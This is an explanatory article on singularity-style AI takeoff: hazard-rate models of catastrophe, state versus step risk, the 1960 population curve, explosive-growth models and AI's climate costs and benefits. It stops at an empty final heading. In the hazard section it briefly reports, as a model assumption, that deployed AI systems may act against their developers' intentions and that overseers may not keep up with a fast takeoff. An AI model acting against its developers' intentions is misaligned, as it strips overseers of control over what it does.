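# Singularity-style takeoff as a route to safety and a source of risk

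## What a singularity-style takeoff is and how its risks are counted

Researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a very rapid acceleration of technology would make humanity safer. Some fear delay, because people already live with nuclear arsenals, a warming climate and the diseases of old age, and each further year with these dangers is another chance for one of them to cause harm. A burst of progress, with AI doing much of the research, might end these dangers sooner. Others fear that such progress would be too fast to control, because it would bring machines that nobody yet understands before governments and safety researchers were ready.

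The two fears are compatible, and much of the dispute is over their relative size. Beckstead (2015) wrote in *Differential technological development* that the two clearest considerations are probably that AI is risky if people are not sufficiently prepared for it, and that it will reduce other risks if they develop it safely. In his simple model of both, based on survey results, faster AI progress could easily lower humanity's risk of an extinction-level catastrophe. But he warned that this result was highly sensitive to a few quantities that are very difficult to estimate, and that different estimates could reverse it.

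### Takeoff and intelligence explosion

A singularity-style takeoff is a period in which technological growth speeds itself up until change is far faster than any in the historical record. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff of this kind in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. For example, a laboratory trains a model that can do part of an AI researcher's job and uses it to develop the next model sooner, and that model can do more of the job. The loop accelerates only if each improvement speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. Many sceptics instead expect returns to diminish until progress levels off.

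Writers differ in how they use the terms "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use both for one chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. It helps to distinguish an intelligence explosion, which concerns AI research, from a singularity-style takeoff, which concerns technology in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, connects the two with the claim that AI able to meaningfully substitute for human research labour would probably drive very rapid technological development.

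In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but he thought it would benefit people only if it was docile enough to help them control it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) called the event a singularity because existing models of the world would stop working at that point. This sense is looser than the finite-time singularity of mathematics, which is a date at which a growth equation gives an infinite value. Vinge expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

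### Whether, how fast, and whether faster is safer

People arguing about takeoff often conflate three questions: whether one will happen, how fast it would be, and whether a faster one would be safer. Answering one of these does little to answer the others.

Early forecasts of a singularity have a mixed record. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and nobody did. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. If he was wrong, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work, leaving people with very powerful computers that never "wake up". He thought a singularity would come if it was possible at all, because automation gives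 such a competitive advantage that a country that outlaws it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He did not find this prospect reassuring, and he listed human extinction among the possible outcomes.

Takeoffs are usually called "hard" or "soft" depending on their speed. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) describes a hard takeoff as swift and radical enough to rupture history, and a soft one as slower and more incremental, producing relatively stable machines that do not go through exponential cycles of self-improvement. Estimates of duration differ by orders of magnitude. Vinge wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or even a day or two, after the first superhuman system. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that at full speed it would take 1.5 years to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts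 at virtually all cognitive tasks. The economist Li Gan (2026) adopts this scale for his own model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Eighteen months is enough time for a laboratory to run tests and perhaps for a legislature to pass an emergency law, while two days is too short for either.

In the last question, "faster" can mean that a takeoff begins sooner or that it runs more quickly once it begins. Some developments do both. Cheaper computer hardware makes machine intelligence arrive sooner and leaves more spare computing power for the first capable system, which gives people less opportunity to respond during the transition. *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group, summarises this reasoning from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject. But a person can consistently want a takeoff that starts early and runs slowly. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for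 Superintelligence* (2026) reaches roughly that position for many settings of its model, favouring a quick move to the capability and then a brief pause before full deployment.

### Hazard rates

To compare a fast path with a slow one, researchers use the hazard rate, a measure borrowed from the study of mortality and environmental disasters. It is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, usually written H, and the probability of catastrophe over that period is 1 − e^(−H).

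If the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year, the cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because the later months endanger only a world that has survived the earlier ones. The two numbers are nearly equal when the cumulative hazard is low, but they diverge as it rises. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a probability of 75 percent, and the probability cannot exceed 100 percent however large the cumulative hazard is.

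Hazards are convenient to work with because, unlike probabilities, they can be added over time and across causes. Two years at 1 percent a month give a cumulative hazard of 0.24, which converts to a probability of 21 percent, whereas doubling the one-year probability would give nearly 23 percent. An analyst can therefore add the hazards from nuclear war, a pathogen and AI, then convert the total to a probability. The arithmetic is exact, but a figure such as 1 percent a month is somebody's judgement, because nobody has observed a series of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate.

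### State risk and step risk

Some dangers build up with time, and others come with a particular advance. The usual source for this distinction is Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom with originating it but notes that some mentions are older than the book.

A state risk is the danger of being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent in that condition. The EA Forum entry gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody can deflect it. A nuclear standoff is also a state risk, because every year that two hostile states keep missiles ready to fire brings some chance of a false alarm or an escalating crisis.

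A step risk is the danger of moving from one condition to another. The standard example is the first launch of a superintelligent system. If its builders have misjudged its goals, the launch causes the harm, whether humanity took five years or fifty to get there. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that Toby Ord calls this transition risk in *The Precipice*.

Put the two into one sum. If the state hazard is s per month, the dangerous period lasts T months, and the step adds a hazard K, then the total is

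H = sT + K.

A faster takeoff reduces T but doesn't change K unless something else changes too. Suppose, for illustration, that the world faces a state hazard of 1 percent a month until the takeoff is over, that a successful takeoff ends this hazard, and that the step itself carries a hazard of 0.50.

| Path | Months | State hazard | Step hazard | Total | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
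| Slow, no extra preparation | 36 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 58% |
| Fast | 12 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 46% |
| Instantaneous | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 39% |
| Slow, step hazard halved by preparation | 36 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 46% |

Going from three years to one cuts the probability by twelve points, which is a strong argument for speed. But even an instantaneous takeoff leaves 39 percent, which is the step risk alone. On the last path, researchers use the two additional years to halve the step hazard, which makes the slow route almost exactly as risky as the fast one. Safety progress of this kind (a fall in the danger of a given technology that comes from research and preparation) makes waiting worthwhile. A further month of delay lowers the total risk only if it reduces the step hazard by more than the state hazard it adds, which is 0.01 a month with these numbers.

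The example assumes that a successful takeoff removes the background danger, which strengthens the case for speed. If the missiles remain afterwards, or if there are new weapons as well, a fast takeoff reduces the risk by less.

AI also carries a state risk of its own, which complicates the case for slowing it down. In Gan's model, a system already in use can act against its developers' intentions, and it has more chances to do so the longer it stays in use. Slowing down spreads the same gain in capability over more months, so it adds state hazard without changing step hazard. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but existing systems remain dangerous. Gan assumes that step hazard depends on how far capability advances, not how quickly. If haste makes each advance more dangerous, for instance because overseers cannot keep up, then slowing down has a further benefit that the formula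 leaves out.

The size of the state risks is disputed. The EA Forum entry associates state risks with nature and step risks with human activity. Since human activity accounts for most existential risk (the risk of extinction or of an equally complete and permanent loss), the entry concludes that most of the danger lies in transitions. The association is loose, because the nuclear standoff is a state risk that humans created. Bostrom also judged in *Superintelligence* that the state risks of the world before AI are low compared with the step risk of AI.

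*Superintelligence 27* records an objection to this judgement from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars and have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them. Some stage between a lifeless planet and a spacefaring civilisation must therefore be extremely hard to pass, and if that stage lies ahead of humanity, something is likely to stop us too. That obstacle is probably not runaway AI of the kind Bostrom describes, because an AI that colonised space would be as visible as a civilisation that did. So, Amodei argued, dangers that come before AI, including ones nobody has thought of, deserve more weight. Commenters replied that the hard stage may be the origin of cellular life, which is already behind us, and that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving the planet. The argument is too speculative to give a value for s, but it shows how much the case for speed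 depends on a quantity that nobody knows well.

### What "safety" means

People who agree on every hazard could still disagree about speed, because they use "safety" to mean different things. Some writers mean the survival of the species, so they treat existential catastrophe as the worst outcome and count every possible future generation. Others mean the survival of the people now alive. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom takes the second view and leaves the first for later work. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette and compares it instead to risky surgery for a heart patient who will die of the disease without it. He writes that the choice is "between different risky trajectories".

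Whether delaying superintelligence is worthwhile can depend on whether future generations count. If a ten-year delay lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would very probably be worthwhile to someone who counts all future generations. If only the living count, the delay saves 80 million expected lives, which is one percent of 8 billion. But Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 620 million over the decade. If superintelligence would have prevented even a quarter of them, the delay would lose more lives than it saved. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. However, *Superintelligence 27* adds that once specific technologies offer a modest chance of greatly extending life, people who care only about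 the living should become wary of catastrophe again, since they would have much more to lose.

Social stability is a different standard from either kind of survival. A takeoff that killed nobody could still put most people out of work, and Vinge expected automation to confine truly productive work to a steadily smaller elite. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the related argument that a society could solve alignment, meaning that AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and still be unprepared for many other effects of rapid change. It therefore rejects the common view that everything depends on alignment. Other people define safety as a habitable environment. By that standard, a takeoff does harm from the first day through the electricity and water that data centres use, and any cleaner technology it yields helps only once someone has built it.

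## The 1960 population curve that reached infinity in November 2026

The best-known finite-time singularity comes from a study of population. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to about two thousand years of world population and extended it until it reached infinity, on Friday 13 November 2026. The year came from the data, but the day was a joke, since it was Heinz von Foerster's birthday.

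In early October 2026, five weeks before it reaches infinity, the curve gives a population of about 1.7 trillion, roughly two hundred times the real one. The forecast has failed, but researchers still study the equation because it fits most of recorded history well and because a closely related equation underlies some forecasts of explosive economic growth driven by AI.

### Why the curve becomes infinite

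A population that grows exponentially has a constant growth rate, so it doubles at fixed intervals. Biologists often expect slower growth, because members of a crowded population compete for food. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply until their numbers level off.

Von Foerster and colleagues thought humans might behave differently because they communicate. People can form coalitions that grow until the whole population resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition is better at reducing hazards and improving living conditions, so the growth rate rises with the number of people.

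In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the population N. It equals N/C, where C is a constant, and the number of people added per year is

dN/dt = N²/C.

Dividing by N² shows that the inverse of the population, 1/N, falls by the same amount, 1/C, every year. A quantity that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a definite date. Call the date t_s. Then 1/N = (t_s − t)/C, and turning this over gives

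N = C/(t_s − t).

When 1/N reaches zero, N is infinite. The population doubles whenever the time left until t_s halves, so a doubling that ends 50 years before t_s takes 50 years, the next takes 25 and the one after that 12.5. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite period. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

The economist Michael Kremer gave the mechanism an explicit economic form in 1993. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, set out his model, which has three assumptions:

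- Output per person stays at subsistence, because people turn any gain in output into more people.
- Output is proportional to (AL)^(1−α), where A is technology, L is the population and α is a number between 0 and 1 that captures diminishing returns.
- Technology grows at a rate BL, where B is a constant, because more people have more ideas and build on the ideas that already exist.

The first two assumptions together imply that the population L grows at (1−α)/α times the growth rate of technology. Substituting BL for the growth rate of technology gives dL/dt = ((1−α)/α)BL², which is the 1960 equation with different constants. The equation has this form because more people produce more technology, which supports more people.

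### How well it fitted, and when it stopped

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted N = C/(t_s − t)^k, estimating all three constants from the data rather than fixing the exponent at 1. They found C = 179 billion, k = 0.990 and t_s = 2026.87, with an uncertainty of 5.5 years on the date. The typical gap between the curve and the data was about 7 percent.

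For 1960 the remaining time is 66.87 years. This raised to the power 0.99 is 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is 2.79 billion people. The historical series in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives an actual population of 3.04 billion, so the curve was about 8 percent too low. The same calculation for other years shows how the curve fit the population at first and later stopped fitting.

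| Year | 1960 curve (billions) | Population in Roodman's series (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.56 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.04 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.27 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.08 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.87 |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.62 |

Thirty years after publication, the curve was within 5 percent of the actual population. But the error was visible earlier in the growth rate. On the curve, the growth rate rises from about 1.7 percent a year in 1968 to 3.7 percent in 2000 and nearly 13 percent in 2019. The actual rate peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Population had been slightly above the curve before the peak, so the totals stayed close to it for decades after the growth rate began to fall.

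This helps to explain why researchers date the end of hyperbolic growth differently. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) finds from growth rates that the 1960 equation describes about 290 years of the industrial era very well, but that a different pattern has held for the last six decades. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) plots the inverse of the population, which falls in a straight line under hyperbolic growth, and finds that it departs from that line only after 2000.

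Yakovenko also disputes when the pattern began. In his analysis, the population grew exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE and somewhat faster than exponentially until about 1700, when growth became hyperbolic on a much steeper path. He attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels. On this account, the 1960 equation describes only three centuries, though its authors and others had assumed it described all of human history.

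Yakovenko's own fit puts the singularity in 2030. Since the population cannot be infinite, he replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion in that year, close to the 2023 population of 8.06 billion. The replacement formula is symmetrical around the peak, so it implies a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062, about the level of 1998. The data support the slowdown much better than the fall, whose shape comes from the choice of formula. The United Nations' main 2024 projection has the population peaking in the mid-2080s, about half a century later than his forecast. That gap is much longer than the delay of a decade or two that he says would be tiny on the scale of human history.

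Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere followed the population closely from 1700 to 2000, rising by about 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people. Yakovenko therefore fitted a related curve to it and predicted that annual emissions will also peak in 2030 and halve by 2070. The concentration would keep rising because the gas stays in the air for centuries, and he estimates warming of 1.8°C by 2030 and 2.7°C by 2070. He set the turning point of the carbon dioxide curve to 2030 in advance to match the population, so the shared peak year should not count as independent confirmation. He also describes his assumption that the concentration will eventually level off as optimistic.

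### Breakdown or a new regime

An infinite population is impossible, so the equation must stop holding before the date arrives. The infinity may be only a fault in the mathematics. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, point out that these equations treat growth as continuous, with each gain feeding back instantly. If growth happens in separate steps, as generations and inventions do, the numbers still become enormous but never reach infinity in finite time. Yakovenko makes a related argument. On a hyperbola, the time needed for substantial growth shrinks towards zero, and he expects the pattern to fail once this time is comparable to a human lifespan.

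These arguments remove the infinity but not the acceleration. Johansen and Sornette prefer to read the singularity as a sign of transition to a qualitatively different regime. They compare it to a coin spinning to rest on a table. In the idealised equations the coin's motion speeds up without limit, but in practice friction stops it abruptly. On this view, the slowdown since about 1970 means humanity has already entered the transition.

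Johansen and Sornette put the critical date at 2052 ± 10 for both population and economic output, but the date is less certain than that margin suggests. A plain power law fitted to the population gave 2078. They got the earlier date by adding oscillations that become more frequent as the singularity approaches, then repeating the fit with a few data points removed from either end. One of the eight versions gave a markedly different answer. A fit to two centuries of the Dow Jones share index gave 2053, close to their estimate. For world output, they tried only 2040, 2050 and 2060 as assumed dates and found that all three fitted the data satisfactorily.

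Their reading is also hard to test, because they count deceleration as support for it, and continued acceleration would have supported it too. But the reading matters for hopes of a technological rescue, because if innovation drives the acceleration, another innovation of the same kind brings the transition closer.

The physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West, with colleagues, developed a version of this argument for cities in 2007. In their equation, as Yakovenko describes it, a city below a certain size shrinks, while a larger one grows explosively towards a singularity. Real cities run short of resources before they reach the singularity, and they need a major innovation to start a new cycle of growth. Each cycle begins with a larger population and reaches its crisis sooner, so open-ended growth requires innovations at ever shorter intervals, and a city that misses one stagnates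 or collapses.

The intervals shrink because, in the simple hyperbola, the time left until the population reaches infinity is C/N, where N is the current population. If C stays at 179 billion, that is 45 years for 4 billion people and 22 years for 8 billion. An innovation that changes C can delay that point, by an amount that depends on how much C changes. Yakovenko objects that a threshold below which a population shrinks and above which it grows explosively may suit cities but does not match the history of the world population, which grew even when it was small.

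### Economic output, and how AI could restart the loop

World population stopped accelerating, but the same argument can be applied to economic output, which has slowed less. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) applies it to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Roodman let the growth rate rise with the size of the economy and added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention could shift the whole later path. He hoped the randomness would make an infinite outcome possible but not inevitable.

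Starting from 2019 economic output, Roodman's fitted model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that growth never explodes, and a median explosion date of 2047, give or take 16 years. This near-certainty holds only if the model is right, and Roodman found signs that it is not. When he used it to predict each period from the preceding data, it underestimated growth in the nineteenth century and overestimated growth since 1990. The date also depends on the data used. In Roodman's technical paper, using every annual figure after 1950 instead of one per decade moves it to 2073, and fitting the same model to population moves it to 2175.

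Roodman also studied an economy with several inputs to see what could produce such behaviour. Suppose labour, capital, skills and technology all start at 1 unit and produce 1 unit of output. Over a generation, investment raises each of them to 2. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is 4. There is now four times as much to invest, so in the next generation each input gains 4 units and triples to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. Growth accelerates because output feeds back into every input, including technology. Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, regardless of output.

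Roodman ran one pair of simulations in which the starting stocks of technology, capital and skills differed by about 0.3 percent, and only one economy exploded. In another simulation, the economy used up natural resources faster than sunlight replenished them, and the explosion turned into a crash in which output fell with the resources. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study, had already considered decline from exhausted resources. Roodman does not treat the crash as a forecast, partly because the people in his model never change their behaviour in response to the damage.

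A serious objection is that growth in the richest economies has been steady for a long time. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, although the economy is now vastly larger. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that one theory can explain both the earlier acceleration and modern steady growth. For ten thousand years, people could accumulate labour, capital and technology together. Then, in the demographic transition, birth rates fell as countries developed. Additional output made people richer but no longer led to a larger population with more inventors.

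*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, an assessment by one of his colleagues, adds that new ideas probably become harder to find. If so, an exponentially growing population is just enough to sustain exponential economic growth, and it is unsurprising that growth hasn't accelerated since 1880. The same theory would predict acceleration if higher output once again led to a larger population.

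AI could restore this link without any change in the birth rate. If AI systems can do the work of human researchers, a company can spend its profits on computers to run more of them. Their discoveries raise output, which pays for more computers. A factory can make chips far more quickly than a family can raise and educate a child. Growth would then accelerate, provided that research effort grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Davidson defines "explosive growth" as more than 30 percent a year, at which the world economy would double in under three years.

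The claim depends on what AI can replace. If some necessary step still needs people, such as running clinical trials or building power stations, human labour will limit growth because more money cannot quickly increase its supply. The population data cannot settle this, because they describe a feedback loop that worked through births, whereas the proposed one would work through machines. Roodman regards AI as the most plausible way for another economic explosion to happen if the long-term pattern continues, but his model contains no AI, and its median date of 2047 is not a forecast of when AI will be able to do research.

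### A change of regime can be good or bad

Von Foerster and colleagues thought technology would continue to feed everyone, and joked that our great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death instead of starving. To prevent this, they proposed controlling fertility so that the average family had slightly more than two children. Birth rates did fall, and in most of the world smaller families came with higher material living standards. The equation showed that the growth rate could not keep rising, but it could not be used to predict whether lower birth rates or famine would stop the rise.

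The proposed future transitions are just as open. Johansen and Sornette imagine a severe recession on a dying planet, with wealthy communities living behind fortifications, but also a society that values knowledge above material wealth and lives within the Earth's resources. Roodman concludes that output might spike, plunge or do both, and he takes the tendency to explode as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that natural constraints let humanity avoid the singularity forecast in 1960 and will also keep the growth of AI from reaching one. Such constraints do rule out infinite growth, but an AI system could cause a catastrophe without being infinitely capable.

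## What faster AI could do for climate and resources, and what it consumes

Roodman's simulated crash, in which an economy uses up its natural resources, has a famous predecessor in *The Limits to Growth*, published in 1972 by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team drew on a computer model called World3. As Herrington (2021) recounts in *Update to limits to growth*, they concluded that if the world kept pursuing economic growth, food production, industrial output and finally population would fall within this century. Anyone who hopes that AI will rescue the environment has to explain how technology would prevent that decline and whether AI would supply the missing technology.

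### Overshoot and its critics

The World3 model links population, industry, farming, pollution and a fixed stock of non-renewable resources. Industry grows because it reinvests part of its output. If five of 100 factories wear out each year and there is enough spare output to build eight new ones, the total grows by three. But as the best ores and fuels run out, mining takes more machinery for each tonne. If mining takes up half of the building effort, industry can build only four factories to replace the five that wear out, and output falls the next year.

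Farms then lose fertiliser and clinics lose supplies, so death rates rise. In the model, society passes the level it can sustain before anyone feels the consequences, because pollution takes years to do harm and a young population keeps growing after birth rates fall. Doubling the model's resources doesn't prevent the collapse, because industry grows larger and pollution ends the growth instead.

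Economists, including Robert Solow, objected that World3 had no prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, which makes it profitable to recycle copper, mine poorer ores or use aluminium wire. Researchers at the University of Sussex added technology to the model that improved by a small percentage every year, and this postponed the collapse indefinitely. Both objections work better for resources than for pollution. A mining company has to pay for copper, but in much of the world a power station can emit carbon dioxide for free, so no price rises as the gas accumulates.

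Later comparisons with data have not settled the matter. Herrington found that growth stops within about a decade in the two scenarios closest to observed trends. One then collapses because of pollution, including greenhouse gases, while the other assumes very rapid innovation and declines more gently. The scenario with the smallest declines fitted worst, though the differences in fit were rarely large. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the model's parameters to match the data better. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses in the coming decade, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later.

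These fits are weaker evidence than they look. Most scenarios resemble one another while everything is still growing, so agreement up to now is little evidence of what happens next, as the 1960 population curve showed. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, also point out that some of the model's key quantities, such as non-renewable resources and persistent pollution, are hard to check against available data. The timing is easier to check. In the original standard run, industrial output falls from the mid-2020s and population from the mid-2030s, according to the website Resilience. *A New Calculation of Global Trends* compares the recalibrated model with world motor vehicle production and finds no sign of the slump that the model implied for 2025 or earlier. An error of a few years would not invalidate the mechanism, but it does make the model a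 poor guide to dates.

### From discovery to repair

The argument that AI could rescue the environment depends on several steps. AI would discover better materials and energy sources, and run grids and factories with less waste. Clean energy would then become cheap, which would make it affordable to repair the damage already done. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

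*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) cites GNoME, a Google DeepMind tool that identified more than 2 million theoretical crystal structures, over 45 times as many as science had previously found. Before one of these crystals improves a battery, someone has to make it, show that it survives thousands of charging cycles and manufacture it cheaply. In fusion, DeepMind and Swiss physicists reported in 2022 that a trained controller had held and shaped the hot plasma inside a research reactor, but no fusion plant yet sells electricity.

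The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, also treats this link as a projection. Its *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres* says only that AI could accelerate innovation in batteries and solar panels. Investors have been cautious too. IEA staff writing in the Italian journal RiEnergia report that only 2 percent of the money raised by energy start-ups has gone to companies with an AI-related focus.

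The best-supported benefit of AI here is running existing buildings, vehicles and plants more efficiently, because companies already use it for this. The IEA's *AI and climate change* gives typical gains of about 10 percent of the energy used by a building's heating and cooling system, 5 to 10 percent from better routes and driving, and over 2 percent in energy efficiency from a better fuel mix in a cement plant. Satellite monitoring with AI also helps oil and gas companies find methane leaks sooner. These gains are at particular sites, so the worldwide total depends on how many owners install the systems.

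Clean energy is becoming cheap without a takeoff. Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026) reports an IEA projection that, if governments carry out their announced policies, renewables will generate half of the world's electricity by 2035 and solar panels will produce more than coal plants. Stern and colleagues expect AI to have little effect on how quickly countries adopt solar and wind power, because both are already affordable and attractive. They expect AI to help mainly by getting more use out of the panels and turbines that people install anyway.

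Removing past damage is the most speculative link. Machines can already extract carbon dioxide from the air, but they need a lot of energy. If they used 2,000 kilowatt-hours of heat and electricity per tonne, removing 35 billion tonnes, about one year's emissions from burning fuel, would take 70,000 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a billion kilowatt-hours). That is more than twice the 32,402 TWh of electricity the world generated in 2025. More efficient machines would help, but large-scale removal would still require a vast expansion of clean energy first, and it would not bring back extinct species.

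### The ledger for 2035

Stern and colleagues made the most detailed peer-reviewed estimate of the savings. They covered electricity, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles, which together cause about half of global greenhouse gas emissions. For each sector, they rated a cleaner alternative on five-grade scales of affordability, attractiveness and accessibility, then used the adoption history of similar technologies to convert the ratings into a market share in 2035. The saving is the difference in emissions between a future in which AI improves the ratings and one in which it doesn't, plus separate estimates for more efficient use of power and vehicles.

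By one estimate, AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035. Electricity accounts for 1.8 billion tonnes and vehicles for 0.5 to 0.6 billion. The remaining 0.9 to 3.0 billion comes from people eating alternative proteins instead of meat and dairy. Food accounts for almost all of the difference between the low and high figures, and for more than half of the high one. To reach the high figure, AI would have to make the substitutes as cheap as the originals in every product category and raise their market share to between 27 and 50 percent, compared with 8 to 14 percent without AI.

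The electricity figure also depends on a demanding assumption, that AI raises the output obtained from solar and wind capacity by up to 20 percent. Forecasting cannot increase the amount of wind. If a full 20 percent gain came only from using electricity that operators now discard, they would have to be discarding a sixth of the potential output today.

*Energy and AI* (IEA, 2025) estimates that existing AI applications could save 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035 if they spread widely in industry, transport and buildings. *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (Axios, 2025) quotes the agency's comparison of such savings to around 5 percent of energy-related emissions. The 1.4-billion-tonne estimate leaves out breakthrough discoveries, so a believer in takeoff would call it far too low. It also assumes adoption that isn't happening. The IEA says there is "currently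 no momentum" to ensure it, and that the effect in 2035 could be marginal.

AI's consumption is easier to measure than its benefits, because data centres buy electricity. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts their consumption at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17 percent from about 415 TWh in 2024. These totals include ordinary computing, but electricity use by AI-focused centres grew by 50 percent in the year. For 2030 the agency projected 950 TWh, about 3 percent of world demand and close to the 945 TWh it had projected a year earlier. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 raises the figure to 1,000 TWh, with AI responsible for about three-quarters of the increase.

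The effect of data centres on the climate depends on how their electricity is generated. Kitson (2026) reports the outlook's emissions forecast in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. A 70 percent rise from the IEA's 2025 figure of 180 million tonnes would bring emissions to roughly 300 million tonnes. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* adds that by 2030 coal will supply about half of the electricity for AI data centres in China and gas about 60 percent in the United States, while renewables will supply nearly 70 percent of data-centre electricity in the European Union.

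| Estimate for 2035 | Million tonnes a year | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Savings, Stern and colleagues | 3,200 to 5,400 | Ambitious use of AI in three sectors |
| Savings, IEA | 1,400 | Existing applications spread widely |
| Data centres, IEA | about 350 | Central projection |
| Data centres, RiEnergia | up to 500 | Rapid adoption of AI |
| Data centres, Stern and colleagues | 400 to 1,600 | Limited to accelerated roll-out of AI |

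In most pairings of estimates, the possible savings exceed the emissions from data centres, but the IEA's 1,400 million tonnes of savings would be less than the 1,600 million tonnes of emissions that Stern and colleagues give for an accelerated roll-out of AI. Data centres will cause most of their emissions whether or not people use AI to help the climate, whereas the savings depend on millions of decisions by grid operators, drivers and shoppers. Both amounts are small next to the 35 billion tonnes that the world emits each year from burning fuel, so on these figures AI at its present level has only a small effect on the climate either way.

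### How cheaper energy use cancels savings

Neither estimate of savings subtracts the rebound effect, the extra consumption that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper. William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when he observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

Suppose a delivery company makes 100 trips a day at 10 kilowatt-hours each, or 1,000 in total. AI plans better routes and cuts the energy per trip to 8 kilowatt-hours, which would save 200 a day if the number of trips stayed the same. But deliveries are now cheaper, so customers order more and the company makes 110 trips. It uses 880 kilowatt-hours and saves only 120. This rebound cancels 80 of the expected 200, or 40 percent. At 125 trips it would cancel the entire saving, and beyond that the company would use more energy than before.

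The same calculation shows how much rebound the ledger could withstand. If E is the expected saving, r the share lost to rebound and D the emissions of data centres, the net saving is

(1 − r)E − D,

which reaches zero when r = 1 − D/E. The IEA's savings are four times the data-centre emissions in its base case, so a rebound of 75 percent would cancel the benefit. If data centres grow quickly, 67 percent would be enough. Pairing the lowest savings in the study by Stern and colleagues with the highest data-centre emissions brings the threshold down to 50 percent. Such losses are large, but they are possible for some uses. The IEA's own example is self-driving cars, which could draw passengers away from buses and trains.

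In AI, efficiency and energy consumption have risen together. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year. If it fell exactly tenfold in 2025 while AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity, they did the equivalent of fifteen times as much work. Some of that growth would have happened without the efficiency gains, because the systems became more useful, so it is not all rebound. Video generation and AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can also use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text generation.

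Economy-wide growth has a similar effect. The IEA estimates that productivity gains from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in 2035, while well-documented applications of AI could save about 3 percent of final energy consumption. The two effects are about the same size, even though the economic model behind the estimate does not include anything like a takeoff. The agency also finds that energy policy and technology affect demand much more than AI-driven growth does.

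### Pollution in richer countries

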